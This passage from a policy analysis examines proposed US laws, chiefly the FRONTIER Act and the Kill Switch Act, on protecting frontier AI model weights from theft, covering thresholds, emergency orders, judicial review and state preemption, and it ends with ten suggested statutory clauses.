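The simplest objection is cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, described five levels of security and concluded that companies could not yet reach the highest, which is meant to stop the most determined attacks by the most capable states. Companies could not obey a law that required that level immediately. Congress could instead set a level they can reach now and raise it on a published schedule. Supporters can also point out that security costs little compared with training the model, at least for companies subject to the FRONTIER Act's framework requirement, which applies only after a company spends $1 billion.

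Smaller companies might still struggle, but exempting them is risky because a thief who wants a powerful model will look for the developer with the weakest security. Under that bill, a developer that had spent $900 million would have to report a theft but not publish a plan for preventing one. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so more models would fall outside the bill as developers learned to train equally capable ones with less computing power. A lower threshold with lighter duties for small companies would be better, particularly if the government paid for vetting and shared its intelligence about attackers.

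A law requiring developers to protect model weights from theft could end up forbidding them to publish those weights, since a company can't guard a file it gives away. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by covering only "nonpublic" weights, and California by covering only "unreleased" ones. A developer can therefore publish weights it previously had to protect. This makes sense because it may decide after testing that a model is safe to publish, and until then it has good reason to keep the weights secure. The FRONTIER Act also requires a company to publish a new risk report when it releases a model's weights. An emergency order could stop a dangerous release, though the company would then have a serious free-speech argument.

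Critics of the June export order fear that any new power will let officials pressure companies they dislike. Michelle De Mooy, writing for Tech Policy Press, accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models, but she distinguishes a process with published thresholds and deadlines from discretion, which "rests on relationships—and too often, on politics". By this test, emergency orders are risky, but a security duty written as a general rule is fairly safe because it applies to every company in advance.

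The FRONTIER Act would limit such orders more than current export law does. Each order would need stated reasons and conditions for ending it. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh facts. Neither the President nor any agency could restrict a model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But courts could not review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June order lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill a similar one could again end before a judge examined the evidence. Officials could also try to avoid the ban on other methods by arguing that they were acting on a different ground, such as the one Commerce gave for its June order, the danger of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models.

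The Kill Switch Act gives companies less protection. A company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied, and the company could then seek review in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's draft, which requires a judge's approval first, protects companies best but would be slowest in an emergency. Congress could combine speed and review by letting an order take effect at once and requiring a judge to hear the company within about a week.

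People who otherwise agree on safety disagree about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters argue that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty different rulebooks. Opponents fear that Congress will replace the state laws with something weaker. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft's wording could override the three state laws on frontier developers. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules, although in June the company argued that states should keep their full powers unless Congress passed a strong law, according to CNA.

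The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the Great American AI Act draft because it overrides state duties only on disclosure of how companies handle catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state statute that only required developers to secure their weights would arguably fall outside all three subjects and survive. Unless Congress explicitly sets a single national standard for model security, a state could impose stricter requirements than the federal government.

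### Clauses that would impose the duties on the example developer

The FRONTIER Act contains several of the clauses a security statute would need, and the nuclear, chemical and cleared-contractor rules contain most of the others. To impose all six duties on the example developer, Congress would have to enact something like the following.

1. A trigger that needs no consent. The duties would apply to anyone who holds the weights of a covered model, whether or not the holder has a federal contract or licence, and would include a cloud company that only stores them. The test should combine computing power, which the company can calculate, with a power to add models that prove equally dangerous. The duties should begin during training, since partly trained weights are worth stealing too.

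2. A stated attacker. The company would have to detect and stop a described threat, such as a foreign intelligence service working with one employee, before a complete copy left its control. An agency would set the details and revise them, and the government would share what it knows about such attackers. "Cybersecurity" alone would leave the locks on the server room in doubt, so the clause should mention physical security.

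3. Vetting, limited to people who can open the weights. The statute would give the FBI authority to check the 300 such employees and set the standard for passing. It would state that lawful foreign residents may qualify, so that the 100 non-citizens among them could keep working if they pass. A person who fails would receive reasons and an independent review. The statute would also have to say how it fits with discrimination law, so that a company that followed it honestly would not face claims for doing so.

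4. An insider-threat programme. A named executive would have to bring together warning signs from the personnel office and the network team. Monitoring under the statute would cover the same 300 people and would leave the other 2,700 employees' messages alone.

5. Incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would do for a theft, provided that the clause also covered serious attempts and approaches by foreign agents. A copy of the report should satisfy any other federal rule that asks for the same facts.

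6. Disclosure of foreign ownership and control. The company would report foreign owners of 5% or more, whether it is public or private, and any foreign investor with a seat on the board. Disclosure alone changes nothing, so the clause would let officials require a remedy, such as keeping that director away from security decisions.

7. Inspection by the government. Inspectors would visit on a neutral schedule, see server rooms and access logs, and go to a judge if the company refused them entry. They would have no right to read customers' conversations. Private auditors could do much of the routine work, but someone with a clearance should test the defences against attacks that only the government knows about.

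8. Protection for what the company hands over. Security plans and inspection reports would need a category of their own, like Safeguards Information, with penalties for officials who leak them. The FRONTIER Act exempts its reviewers' reports from public records requests, which keeps journalists from obtaining them but does not stop a spy inside the agency.

9. Penalties large enough to matter. A fine of $1 million a day would be serious for a company that earns $800 million a year, but much less so for one that earns fifty times as much, so the EU's method of setting fines as a share of turnover would work better. An agency could also issue urgent security orders, which would expire unless a court or an independent board upheld them.

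10. A rule on publication. The statute would state that the duties end if the developer lawfully releases the weights to the public. Any power to stop a release would stand in a separate section with its own test, so that if a court struck it down on free-speech grounds, the duty to guard unreleased weights would survive.
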